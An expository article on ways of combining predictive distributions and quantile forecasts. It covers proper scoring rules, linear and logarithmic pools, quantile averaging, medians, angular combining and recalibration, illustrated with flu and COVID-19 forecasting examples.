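# Combining predictive distributions and quantile forecasts from several models

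## Forecasts as distributions, and how they are scored

A probabilistic forecast describes how likely each possible value of an uncertain number is, whereas a point forecast gives only one value. When several models forecast the same number, someone who needs one forecast can pick a single model or combine them all. The study of forecast combination covers which operation to use, how much weight to give each model, and whether the combined forecast is better than the individual ones.

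During the US flu season, research groups send the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) weekly forecasts of how many people hospitals will admit with flu, each with a median and a set of intervals around it. In one week of November 2026, 36 groups supplied 46 eligible forecasts, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026). The agency combined them into one forecast, with a range of 8,300 to 34,400 admissions for the week ending 28 November. The actual count was 17,955, according to Endemicity's *Influenza* (2026), a web page that tracks the hospital reports. The range contained the outcome, but its top is more than four times its bottom. One success is also almost no evidence of how good the method is, so judging it requires many forecasts and a way of scoring them.

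A predictive distribution is a probability distribution used as a forecast. It is usually given as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), F, where F(x) is the probability that the outcome will be x or less. Inverting the CDF gives quantiles. The outcome has probability τ of being at or below the quantile at level τ. A quantile forecast lists several quantiles, and pairs of them bound prediction intervals. For example, the 10% and 90% quantiles bound the central 80% interval. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many teams during the pandemic, asked for 23 quantiles at levels from 1% to 99%. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain that the Hub chose quantiles because they work at any scale, whereas bins are hard to agree on in advance when nobody knows what range of counts to expect in a new outbreak.

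A combined forecast is a single distribution made from the forecasts of several component models. It might be a linear pool, which averages the components' probabilities, or a quantile average, which averages their values at each probability level. The weights can be equal, or they can be set by a procedure such as stacking, which optimizes the combined forecast's score on data not used to fit the components.

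Epidemiologists usually call a combined forecast an ensemble. Meteorologists use the word for a set of runs of a weather model, each started from a slightly different estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. Forecasters treat these runs as a sample from one predictive distribution, so a whole weather ensemble can be a single component of a combined forecast.

Merging distributions is a second-best procedure. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) point out in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that, in theory, it is best to pool the information behind the forecasts and issue one distribution based on all of it. In practice, the data are too large or confidential, or nobody can say exactly what an expert's judgement rests on, so only the distributions are available.

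The main ideas came from separate fields. In 1906 Francis Galton found that the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was remarkably close to the truth (retold in *Forecast combinations*, a 2022 review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues). In 1912 the biologist S. B. Vincent built learning curves using a method very close to quantile averaging, which is why quantile averaging is also called Vincentization. The usual reference for the linear pool is a 1961 paper by Stone. In 1969 Bates and Granger showed how to weight two point forecasts to minimize the variance of the combined error, and most of the later literature grew from that paper. For decades that literature dealt mainly with point forecasts, and the shift towards whole distributions is fairly recent.

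### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. The simplest check is interval coverage. Out of many 80% intervals, about 80% should contain the outcome. Forecasters can compute coverage across dates or locations. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater signals, computes the share of locations whose interval contained the actual value on a single date.

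Coverage tests one interval at a time. To test the whole distribution, an evaluator takes each past forecast F and its outcome y and computes F(y), the probability integral transform (PIT). If an outcome of 35 lands on the forecast's 90% quantile, the PIT value is 0.9. When a forecaster issues the true distribution every time, all PIT values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and their histogram is flat. A U-shaped histogram means outcomes land in the tails too often, so the distributions are too narrow, or underdispersed. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, or overdispersed, and a slope suggests bias. Gneiting and Ranjan measure dispersion by the variance of the PIT. A uniform variable between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so a forecast is overdispersed if its PIT variance is below 1/12 and underdispersed if it is above.

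Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, and measuring it requires no outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed making the distributions as sharp as possible, subject to calibration, an aim most of the field has since adopted. They motivated it with a simulation in which a flat histogram was nearly useless for telling good forecasters from poor ones.

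In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws a number μ from a standard normal distribution, then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that second distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. The unfocused forecaster knows μ but blends in a second normal distribution, shifted one unit up or down at random. Hamill's forecaster, named after the author of an earlier example, picks at random among three flawed forecasts, of which one is too high by half a unit, one is too low by half a unit and one is too wide. All four produce essentially flat PIT histograms.

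| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals | Log score | CRPS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 |

Lower values are better in the last two columns, whose formulas are given below. The climatological forecaster is well calibrated, but its intervals are 41% wider than necessary because it ignores available information.

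"Sharp subject to calibration" is a working rule, not a theorem. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured, in deliberately loose terms, that following it fully is equivalent to issuing the true distribution. They also built examples in which a forecaster passes the PIT test exactly and is still sharper, on average, than the true distributions, so a flat PIT histogram alone is too weak a calibration requirement for the rule.

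### The scores

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into one number that reflects calibration and sharpness. It is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the distribution they actually believe. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

The log score is the negative logarithm of the density f, or for counts the probability, that the forecast gave to the outcome:

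LogS(F, y) = −log f(y)

The log score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the observed value, and the penalty is infinite if that probability was zero. FluSight, CDC's flu forecasting programme, used to cap the penalty at 10, but Bracher and colleagues note that the cap makes the score improper. The log score also doesn't work for quantile forecasts, because they don't specify a density beyond the outermost quantiles, and outcomes there affect the average score most.

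For a single quantile q at level τ, the quantile loss is

QL(τ; q, y) = (1{y ≤ q} − τ)(q − y)

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. Take the 90% quantile. Every unit by which the outcome lands above q costs 0.9, and every unit below costs 0.1. With costs that lopsided, the report with the lowest expected loss is the value that the outcome exceeds one time in ten. At τ = 1/2 the loss is half the absolute error. Modellers also use the formula to produce forecasts in the first place: as Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2024) describe in *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning*, a regression that minimises quantile loss estimates that quantile.

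The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole distribution. It is the squared gap between the forecast CDF and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, summed over all thresholds x. It also equals twice the quantile loss, integrated over all levels:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx = 2 ∫₀¹ QL(τ; F⁻¹(τ), y) dτ

A third form of the CRPS is perhaps the easiest to picture. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and y is the outcome, then CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|. This is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the forecast's spread, measured as the average distance between two draws. The score is in the units of the data, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error.

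For a central interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, the interval score is

IS(α; l, u, y) = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y)·1{y < l} + (2/α)(y − u)·1{y > u}

The first term is the width of the interval, and the other two penalize outcomes outside it. Suppose an 80% interval runs from 10 to 30 and the outcome is 35. Then α is 0.2 and the score is 20 + (2/0.2) × 5 = 70. An interval from 10 to 40 would have scored 30. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is 40 instead of 10 because misses should be rarer.

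The weighted interval score (WIS) puts together the median m and K intervals:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × IS(αₖ)] / (K + ½)

With these weights, the WIS equals twice the quantile loss averaged over the 2K + 1 quantiles, so it approximates the CRPS. Bracher and colleagues compared the two scores for 26 flu models from the 2016/17 season and found almost perfect agreement with 23 quantiles.

*Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) includes example forecasts of flu admissions in Massachusetts for the week ending 24 December 2022. One model's quartiles were 563, 664 and 803, and a baseline model's were 566, 582 and 598. The outcome was 769. The first model's 50% interval contains the outcome, so its interval score is its width, 240. The baseline's interval is 32 wide, but the outcome is 171 above it, so its score is 32 + 4 ×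 171 = 716. Combining these scores with the errors of the medians, 105 and 187, gives a WIS of 75 for the first model and about 182 for the baseline.

Proper scores can rank the same forecasts differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count, one with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the other with mean 80 and standard deviation 27, when the outcome is 190. The wider forecast has a slightly better log score (9.37 against 9.69, where lower is better) because its heavier tail gave 190 a higher probability. The narrower forecast has a better WIS (88.9 against 105.3, according to the 2022 *Correction* by Bracher, Ray and colleagues) because its quantiles are closer to 190. The WIS ranking seems more sensible for a hospital planning beds, but the case for the log score is stronger where a single badly misguided forecast would do great harm.

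### Relative scores and what an average leaves out

A WIS of 75 admissions is hard to interpret alone because all models make bigger errors in big states and bad weeks. Evaluators therefore divide it by the score of a reference forecast. This ratio, the relative WIS, is below 1 when the model beats the reference. In the Massachusetts case, the model's relative WIS against the baseline is 75/182, or 0.41. The reference in CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) is a model that carries last week's admissions forward, while in *EpiFlow* it is ARIMA, a standard time series model, so a relative WIS of 0.8 represents a different level of skill in each.

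*EpiFlow* also uses a pairwise version, which is common among epidemic forecasting hubs. This version takes the ratio of mean scores for every pair of models, and a model's relative skill is the geometric mean of the ratios that involve it. If each ratio covers only the targets that both models forecast, a team gains nothing by skipping difficult weeks.

Averages hide things, and coverage is the main one. Bracher and colleagues compared two models over the 2016/17 flu season: KCDE, a kernel density method, and SARIMA, a seasonal time series model. KCDE had the better average WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35. Yet its 80% intervals contained 100% of the outcomes, while SARIMA's contained 88%. Anyone who took KCDE's 80% range at its word would have been badly misled about the uncertainty, and the average score gives no hint of it. (One season of weekly forecasts is a small sample, admittedly.)

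An average score also doesn't show when forecasts were wrong. In the 2025–26 season the FluSight ensemble, CDC's combined forecast, was one of 12 models that consistently beat the baseline in every jurisdiction, but its national 50% and 95% intervals missed the late-December rise in admissions and the mid-January fall. Large places also dominate any unscaled average, because the penalty for forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur is a hundred times the penalty for forecasting 2 when 4 occur. Bracher and colleagues defend that weighting on public health grounds, but it means a model can have a good national average and still forecast poorly for small states.

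### The average component and the best component

"The combined forecast was better" can mean that it beat the average score of its components or that it beat the best of them. In the Massachusetts example, only the first is true. Averaging the two forecasts' quantiles level by level gives 564.5, 623 and 700.5, for a WIS of 117. That is better than the components' average of 128 but much worse than the better component's score of 75.

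In real seasons, the combined forecast often scores worse than the best single model. In the *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, the best flu model had a mean WIS of 128.6 and the combined forecast had 140.8. In CDC's evaluation of 2025–26, the FluSight ensemble ranked 7th of 39 models. Shandross and colleagues conclude from the epidemic literature that a combined forecast does not always beat the best model but is typically more consistent.

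Losing to the best model matters less if no one could have picked that model beforehand. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that model performance varied by season and that no single type of model consistently led. The winner's margin is also partly luck, since some of the 39 entrants will score well by chance. A fairer comparison is with the model that had the best record up to the date of the forecast, because a health agency could have used it.

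## Mathematical results: averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles

The combined forecast for Massachusetts averaged two models' quantiles. Averaging their probabilities would have produced a different forecast. Much of the theory of combining distributions is about this choice, and much of it can be worked out in a few lines of algebra.

### Vertical and horizontal averaging

Take N component forecasts with CDFs F₁, …, F_N, quantile functions Q₁, …, Q_N and nonnegative weights wᵢ that sum to 1. The linear pool is

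F(x) = Σ wᵢFᵢ(x)

and the quantile average is

Q(τ) = Σ wᵢQᵢ(τ)

On a graph of the CDFs, with values on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical axis, the linear pool averages the heights of the curves at a given value, so it is called vertical averaging. Quantile averaging is called horizontal averaging because it averages the values at which the curves reach a given probability.

Suppose two equally weighted models forecast N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. Their 97.5% quantiles are 0.96 and 2.96, which average to 1.96. The shifts of −1 and +1 cancel at every quantile level, so the quantile average is N(0, 1), with a central 95% interval of ±1.96.

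The linear pool is wider. At x = 1.96 the first model's CDF is 0.998 and the second's is 0.831. The average is 0.915, so the pool has 8.5% of its probability above 1.96 instead of 2.5%. Its 95% interval is about ±2.65, or 35% wider than the quantile average's. (The pool's density has a flat top. If the two means were any further apart, it would have two peaks.)

To see where the extra width comes from, think of a draw from the pool as having two stages: pick model i with probability wᵢ, then draw from that model's forecast. If component i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the expected square of the draw is Σ wᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ²). Subtracting the square of the pool's mean, μ = Σ wᵢμᵢ, leaves

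Var = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first term is the average variance of the components, and the second measures how much their means disagree. In the example each term is 1, so the pool's variance is 2. Wang and colleagues point out that diversity therefore makes a linear pool less sharp, even though the standard advice for point forecasts is to combine diverse models.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler proved in *Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) that the two averages have the same mean and that the quantile average's variance is never larger than the pool's. Both results follow from writing a draw from the quantile average as Σ wᵢQᵢ(U), where U is a random level between 0 and 1 and Qᵢ(U) is component i's quantile at that level. The expected value of this sum is Σ wᵢμᵢ, the same as the pool's. Its standard deviation is at most Σ wᵢσᵢ, because the standard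 deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so the variance is at most Σ wᵢσᵢ². The pool's variance is Σ wᵢσᵢ² plus a second term that is never negative.

If the components differ only in location and scale, as normal distributions do, the quantile average keeps their shape and its standard deviation is exactly the weighted average of theirs. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, note that the equal means of the two averages also make empirical comparisons easier to interpret. If both use the same weights, any difference in accuracy must come from their spread or shape.

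### A pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

In 2004 Hora proved that a linear pool of two different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan later found a much shorter proof that covers any number of forecasts and gives the direction of the error.

The proof uses the PIT values. When the outcome y arrives, the pool's PIT value is Σ wᵢFᵢ(y), the weighted average of the components' PIT values Zᵢ. Its variance is

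Var(Z) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) ≤ maxᵢ Var(Zᵢ)

because no covariance can exceed the largest variance. Calibrated components all have a PIT variance of 1/12. The pool could match that only if the components' PIT values were perfectly correlated, and since they all cover the same range from 0 to 1, they would then have to be identical. So if the forecasts differ, the pool's PIT variance is below 1/12 and the pool is overdispersed. Full calibration isn't even necessary for this. The components need only have the right PIT variance and PIT values that cover the whole range.

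Gneiting and Ranjan also conclude that a linear pool with positive weights can never be the correct distribution given all the forecasts, even if every component is the correct distribution given its own information.

Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives an example in which the linear pool is too wide. The outcome is the sum of three independent standard normal signals and noise whose variance is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Each of three forecasters sees one signal, knows the noise variance and issues the correct distribution given that information. Their forecasts have an average variance of 3.5. The mean of the three forecasts has an expected squared error of only 2.83, because it draws on all three signals. The combined distribution should therefore be narrower than its components, but the linear pool has an average variance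 of 4.17 because it adds the disagreement between the means to the components' average variance.

Quantile averaging leaves the variance at 3.5, which is also too wide. Krüger proves more generally that, under mild conditions, a quantile average of calibrated forecasts fails the strict form of calibration, in which the outcomes that follow any given forecast have exactly the forecast distribution. The quantile average still improves on the pool, because it is narrower without being overconfident.

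An overdispersed forecast can still be a good one. When Krüger simulated this set-up, each forecaster alone had a mean CRPS of 1.05, while the equally weighted pool scored 0.96 and the quantile average 0.95. A forecast based on all three signals would have scored 0.68. The information that both averages lose therefore affects the score far more here than the choice between them.

Changing the weights cannot correct overdispersion in general, because a linear pool is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed component. If outcomes follow N(0, 1) and the components are N(0, 2) and N(0, 3), every set of weights gives a distribution that is too wide. Correcting this requires a further transformation, such as the beta-transformed linear pool.

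The same inequality helps explain why the linear pool often works well in practice. Pooling lowers the high PIT variances of components that are too narrow, and Gneiting and Ranjan note that real component forecasts frequently are. If the outcomes in the earlier example of two normal forecasts actually follow N(0, 2), each model's 95% interval contains only 73% of outcomes, while the quantile average's interval contains 83% and the linear pool's 94%.

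The pool doesn't reliably correct overconfidence, though, because how much it widens the forecast depends on how far apart the models are. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl observed in 2014 that the pool may remain overconfident if its components are overconfident and similar.

### Sampling noise or real uncertainty

When models have a long record of forecasts, a forecaster can try both averages and keep the better one. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) consider cases where that is impossible, such as projecting what would happen under a public health policy that may never take effect.

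They argue that the choice should depend on why the models disagree. If each model is a noisy estimate of the same distribution, the differences between models resemble sampling error and should cancel, as they do under quantile averaging. If the models represent different possibilities, any of which might be true, the spread between them is real uncertainty, and the linear pool preserves it.

The two normal forecasts fit either description, and the forecasts alone are not enough to tell which is correct. If the true distribution is N(0, 1), one model is a unit too low and the other is a unit too high. The quantile average is then exactly right, and the pool's 95% interval contains 99% of outcomes. If instead one of the models is right, with an even chance of either, the pool is exactly right and the quantile average's 95% interval contains only 83% of outcomes.

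Howerton and colleagues illustrated the argument by simulating an outbreak in a population of 1,000. Four epidemic models assumed different average transmission rates. In one version, two models also assumed that immunity wanes and two that it lasts. The first target was the total number of cases in 52 weeks. With waning immunity, the infection either dies out after the first wave, at 500 to 1,000 cases, or persists and causes 1,500 to 2,000. The linear pool kept a peak in each range. Quantile averaging moved the upper peak to between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, between the two plausible ranges. Over ten possible truths, the pool had the better CRPS for 84% of simulated outcomes.

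The second target was the number of cases in the worst week. The first wave is the largest, so waning immunity hardly affects this number, and the models' forecasts of it differed mainly because of their transmission rates. The quantile average was better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the four models' rates.

These results illustrate the argument more than they test it, since the simulated truths came from the same family of models as the forecasts. A 54% success rate is also only slightly better than chance. In practice, forecasters seldom know why their models disagree. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that details of the models may be unavailable and that one set of forecasts can contain both kinds of disagreement. They suggest checking whether different combination methods would lead to different decisions. In the wrong setting,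 a linear pool exaggerates the probability of extreme events and may prompt drastic action, while a quantile average understates it and may leave a health agency unprepared.

### The case for the linear pool under the CRPS

Krüger's argument for the linear pool doesn't require anyone to diagnose the disagreement. It concerns kernel scores, a family of proper scoring rules with the form

S(F, y) = E[L(X, y)] − ½ E[L(X, X′)]

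where X and X′ are again independent draws from the forecast and L measures how far apart two values are. Using the absolute difference for L gives the CRPS. For every kernel score, the linear pool satisfies

S(F, y) = Σ wᵢS(Fᵢ, y) − D

where D is the sum of wᵢwⱼd(Fᵢ, Fⱼ) over all pairs of components. For the CRPS, d is the squared gap between the two CDFs, summed over all thresholds. The proof for the CRPS applies a familiar fact at each threshold: the squared error of an average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the numbers that went into the average.

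D doesn't depend on y, so the pool beats the average score of its components by the same amount whatever the outcome, and a forecaster can calculate that amount in advance. For the two normal forecasts it is 0.24.

Quantile averaging comes with a weaker guarantee. Quantile loss is a convex function of the forecast quantile, so the loss of an average quantile is never more than the average loss. Taylor and Meng prove the corresponding result for the CRPS: the quantile average never scores worse than the weighted average of its components. The size of the gain, however, depends on the outcome. These are the CRPS values for the two normal forecasts:

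| Outcome | Average score of the two models | Linear pool | Quantile average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 2.20 | 2.44 |

The quantile average does better when the outcome falls between the two models' means, but it gains almost nothing when the outcome is far outside them. The pool's gain is constant, which protects against such outcomes but doesn't make the pool better on average. If outcomes usually fall between the means, the quantile average will do better on average.

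Krüger gives two further reasons to use the pool. For a finite set of possible outcomes, it is the distribution with the smallest average divergence d from the components, so it is the natural choice for representing a group's consensus. The pool also works for categories and for several variables at once, whereas quantile averaging applies mostly to a single continuous quantity. The first reason seems stronger for summarizing opinions than for forecasting, because a distribution can be close to all the components but far from the outcome.

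Any forecast implies an expected score for itself. The disagreement D makes the pool's actual score better than the components' average, but it makes the pool's implied score worse than their average. If the components are right on average about their own accuracy, the pool's implied score is worse than its actual score by 2D on average. This is the overdispersion result expressed in units of the score.

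### The logarithmic pool

The logarithmic pool multiplies densities instead of averaging probabilities:

f(x) = c × f₁(x)^w₁ × … × f_N(x)^w_N

where the constant c makes the density integrate to 1. It is to the log score roughly what the linear pool is to the CRPS. Krüger notes that it has the smallest average divergence from the components when the log score defines the divergence. The log score's divergence is asymmetric, however, and reversing its two arguments makes the linear pool the answer.

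For N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), the logarithmic pool is N(0, 1), the same as the quantile average. The two rules differ when the components have different variances. In an example from Howerton and colleagues, one normal forecast has mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and another has mean 120 and standard deviation 5. Quantile averaging gives a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 7.5. The logarithmic pool weights each mean by the inverse of its variance, so the narrower forecast counts four times as much, and the result has mean 116 and standard deviation 6.3. This weighting is sensible if the narrow forecast rests on better information, but harmful if it is merely overconfident. The logarithmic pool also gives zero density to any outcome that has zero density in a component with positive weight, because it multiplies the component densities.

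In *Locking and Quacking*, Yao, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) favour the logarithmic pool because linear pools of Bayesian predictions typically have several peaks. If each component's log density is concave, as a normal distribution's is, the logarithmic pool has only one peak.

The main obstacle is the normalizing constant c, which changes with the weights and is often hard to compute. Yao and colleagues avoid computing it by choosing weights with the Hyvärinen score, which uses only derivatives of the log density, so c drops out. They tested this on two simple normal models and four possible true distributions, repeating each case 100 times. The logarithmic pool was among the best of six methods on the log score in all four cases. Their method works only for continuous outcomes, and drawing samples from the combined distribution takes extra work.

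### The quantile-wise median

All of these rules use every component, so one bad forecast can make the combined forecast much worse. The quantile-wise median instead takes the median of the components' quantiles at each level. Epidemic forecasting hubs have often used it.

Suppose a third model joins the original two and forecasts N(10, 1). The mean of both averages jumps from 0 to 3.33, and the linear pool's variance rises from 2 to almost 24. The median is N(1, 1), and it would be the same if the third model had forecast N(1000, 1). This table gives the mean and standard deviation that each rule produces, with equal weights, in the three examples:

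| Rule | N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) | Means 100 and 120, standard deviations 10 and 5 | N(−1, 1), N(1, 1) and N(10, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 0 and 1.41 | 110 and 12.7 | 3.33 and 4.89 |
| Quantile average | 0 and 1 | 110 and 7.5 | 3.33 and 1 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0 and 1 | 116 and 6.3 | 3.33 and 1 |
| Quantile-wise median | 0 and 1 | 110 and 7.5 | 1 and 1 |

The choice between combining vertically and horizontally matters much less with the median. Hora and colleagues showed in 2013 that the median of the probabilities at each value gives the same distribution as the median of the quantiles at each level. CDFs never slope downwards, so with an odd number of them the middle curve is the same whether they are compared vertically or horizontally. With an even number, the median averages the two middle curves, and the direction of averaging matters. In the first two columns of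 the table, for instance, the quantile-wise median equals the quantile average.

One drawback of the median forecast is that its mean may differ from the average of the components' means. Taylor and Meng also report, citing the 2013 work, that a median of calibrated forecasts is still overdispersed, though less so than the linear pool.

Resistance to outliers helps only if the outliers are mistaken. Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate to their simulation, then discarded the highest and lowest probabilities at each value before pooling, a form of trimming that becomes the median when taken to its extreme. In forecasts of cases in the worst week, the trimmed pool beat the untrimmed one for 69% of outcomes. But none of the simulated truths had the fifth model's transmission rate. If only the outlying model included a real danger, trimming would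 remove the warning.

### Averaging at an angle

Taylor and Meng proposed a compromise between vertical and horizontal averaging. They rescale the horizontal axis to unit length and draw parallel lines that slope downwards across the CDFs at an angle θ. Each line meets every component's CDF once, and averaging the coordinates of these points gives a point on the combined CDF. An angle of 0° gives the quantile average and 90° gives the linear pool.

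The mean is the same at every angle, and the variance is always lower than the pool's. If the components are symmetric and single-peaked, with the same shape and scale, the variance rises steadily with the angle. Fitting this one parameter to past scores can therefore adjust the spread.

Taylor and Meng tested angular combining on forecasts of weekly COVID-19 deaths for the United States, the 50 states and Washington, DC. They scored 74 weeks of forecasts with a measure equivalent to the WIS. With equal weights on the models, angular averaging was on average 0.8% better than the linear pool across the 52 series, while quantile averaging was 5.0% worse. For the national series alone, quantile averaging was 5.5% better than the pool and angular averaging was 4.8% better.

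Fitting the angle may have hurt the forecasts more than it helped. A fixed angle of 67.5° improved on the pool by 1.4%, and fixed angles of about 80° to 85° did best on average across the 52 series, although nobody could have known that beforehand. The median, which has no parameter to fit, improved on the pool by 1.9%.

The gains elsewhere were also small. Angular averaging improved on the pool by an average of 0.3% for surveys of economic forecasters and by 0.6% for equal-weight combinations of three electricity price models. The electricity data covered four years of daily forecasts, and the improvement was statistically significant for 16 of the 24 hours of the day.

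A single angle can't suit a distribution that should be averaged one way in the tails and another way in the centre. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng vary the angle across the distribution by drawing lines that radiate from up to three points. The rule can, for example, average horizontally in the tails and vertically in the centre. They prove that for certain sets of symmetric components with equal means and different spreads, the combined distribution can be narrower than the quantile average or wider than the linear pool.

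They tested this rule on the last 42 weeks of the same COVID-19 data, and again gave the models equal weights:

| Rule | Average improvement over the linear pool, 52 series | Improvement for the national series | Average width of 95% intervals, deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | 0% | 0% | 706 |
| Quantile average | −4.5% | 12.5% | 377 |
| Angular averaging | 2.2% | 9.3% | 492 |
| Quantile-adaptive averaging | 4.0% | 11.1% | 369 |

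The adaptive rule had the best average result, but plain quantile averaging beat it on the national series. The evidence for the adaptive rule also comes from only one pandemic, and Yu and colleagues didn't compare it with the median, which had performed better than angular averaging in the earlier test on the same data.

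## Mathematical results: correcting the spread of a combined forecast

Angular averaging adjusts the width of a combined forecast by changing the direction of averaging. A forecaster can also keep the linear pool and correct its spread by adjusting either the components as they go into the pool or the pool's probabilities afterwards.

### Narrowing or recentring the components

The spread-adjusted linear pool rescales each component around its own median:

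G(y) = Σ wᵢFᵢ⁰((y − mᵢ)/c)

Here mᵢ is the median of component i, Fᵢ⁰ is its CDF shifted so that the median is 0, and c is a scale parameter that all components share. Setting c = 1 gives the ordinary linear pool, and a smaller c narrows every component. Meteorologists first used a version of this rule as an ad hoc fix, after noticing that their pools of roughly calibrated forecasts were too wide. Gneiting and Ranjan, who generalized it, cite published estimates of c between 0.65 and 1.03.

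For the two normal forecasts N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), the spread-adjusted pool is an equal mixture of N(−1, c²) and N(1, c²), so its variance is c² + 1. The 1 comes from the disagreement between the means, and c does not affect it. Setting c = 0.5 narrows the 95% interval from ±2.65 to ±1.82, but the density now has peaks near −1 and 1 and is only about a quarter as high at 0 as at the peaks, which is strange if the truth probably lies between the two means.

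The centred linear pool, which Knüppel and Krüger propose in *Forecast uncertainty, disagreement, and the linear pool*, removes the disagreement instead. It shifts each component's mean to the pool's mean, then averages the probabilities. The pool's variance is then the average of the component variances, with no extra parameter to estimate. In the example, both components move to N(0, 1). For the forecasts with means 100 and 120 and standard deviations 10 and 5, the centred pool has a standard deviation of 7.9, slightly more than that of the quantile average.

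Their argument applies the fact behind the linear pool's CRPS gain to the forecast means: the pooled mean's squared error is the components' average squared error minus the disagreement between their means. So if the components' variances match their squared errors on average, the pool's variance should be the average variance minus the expected disagreement. The linear pool adds the disagreement instead, so its variance is too large by twice the expected disagreement. The centred pool's variance is too large by the expected disagreement. In the earlier example of three forecasters who each see one signal, the excess is 1.33 for the linear pool and 0.67 for the centred pool.

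Knüppel and Krüger prove that disagreement is uncorrelated with the squared error of the pooled mean when the forecast means and the outcome are jointly normal, the means are unbiased and the weights minimize the squared error. Under these conditions, disagreement doesn't help identify the dates when the forecast will be badly wrong, which would have been a reason to keep it. The conditions are strict, and bad weights alone can break the result. If one model is far better than the other but both get equal weight, a large disagreement means that the pool is far from the better model.

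The centred pool is also the wrong choice when the models represent different possibilities. If one of the two normal forecasts is right and each is equally likely to be the right one, each model's expected squared error is 3, but its stated variance is 1, so the assumption about the variances fails.

### Relabelling the pool's probabilities

Suppose only 4% of past outcomes fell below the pool's 10% quantiles. A forecaster could then reissue those values as 4% quantiles. Doing this at every level means passing the pool's CDF, F, through an increasing function τ that maps [0, 1] onto itself, so the new forecast is τ(F(y)). *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (Wu and Griffin, 2026) shows that the best τ under the log score is the CDF of the pool's PIT values. Forecasters don't know this CDF exactly, so they have to estimate it from past PIT values.

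The beta-transformed linear pool uses a two-parameter approximation:

F(y) = B_{α,β}(Σ wᵢFᵢ(y))

B_{α,β} is the CDF of the beta distribution with density proportional to u^(α−1)(1 − u)^(β−1) on (0, 1). If the weights are fixed, choosing α and β by the log score is equivalent to fitting a beta distribution to the pool's past PIT values.

The combined density is the pool's density multiplied by the beta density evaluated at the pool's CDF. When α and β are equal and above 1, this raises the centre and lowers the tails. Equal values below 1 do the reverse, and α = β = 1 changes nothing. Probability moves towards higher outcomes if α is larger than β, and towards lower ones if β is larger. Bassetti, Casarin and Ravazzolo (2015), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions*, separate the shift from the change in spread by using the beta distribution's mean,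 α/(α + β), and the sum α + β, which controls how concentrated it is.

Take the two normal forecasts again, with α = β = 2. The beta density is 6u(1 − u), and integrating it from 0 to p gives

B(p) = 3p² − 2p³

The upper end of the new 95% interval is the value where B(p) = 0.975. Solving 3p² − 2p³ = 0.975 gives p ≈ 0.906, so the new 97.5% quantile is the old pool's 90.6% quantile. That quantile is about x = 1.89, where the two models' CDFs are 0.998 and 0.813, which average to 0.906. By symmetry, the new interval is about ±1.89, down from ±2.65.

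Whether that is an improvement depends on the outcomes. The next table shows the share of outcomes that fall inside each rule's 95% interval under the two possible truths from the earlier discussion of why models disagree.

| Rule | 95% interval | Coverage if the truth is N(0, 1) | Coverage if one model is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear pool | ±2.65 | 99% | 95% |
| Spread-adjusted, c = 0.78 | ±2.28 | 98% | 90% |
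| Beta-transformed, α = β = 1.5 | ±2.17 | 97% | 88% |
| Centred pool | ±1.96 | 95% | 83% |
| Beta-transformed, α = β = 2 | ±1.89 | 94% | 81% |

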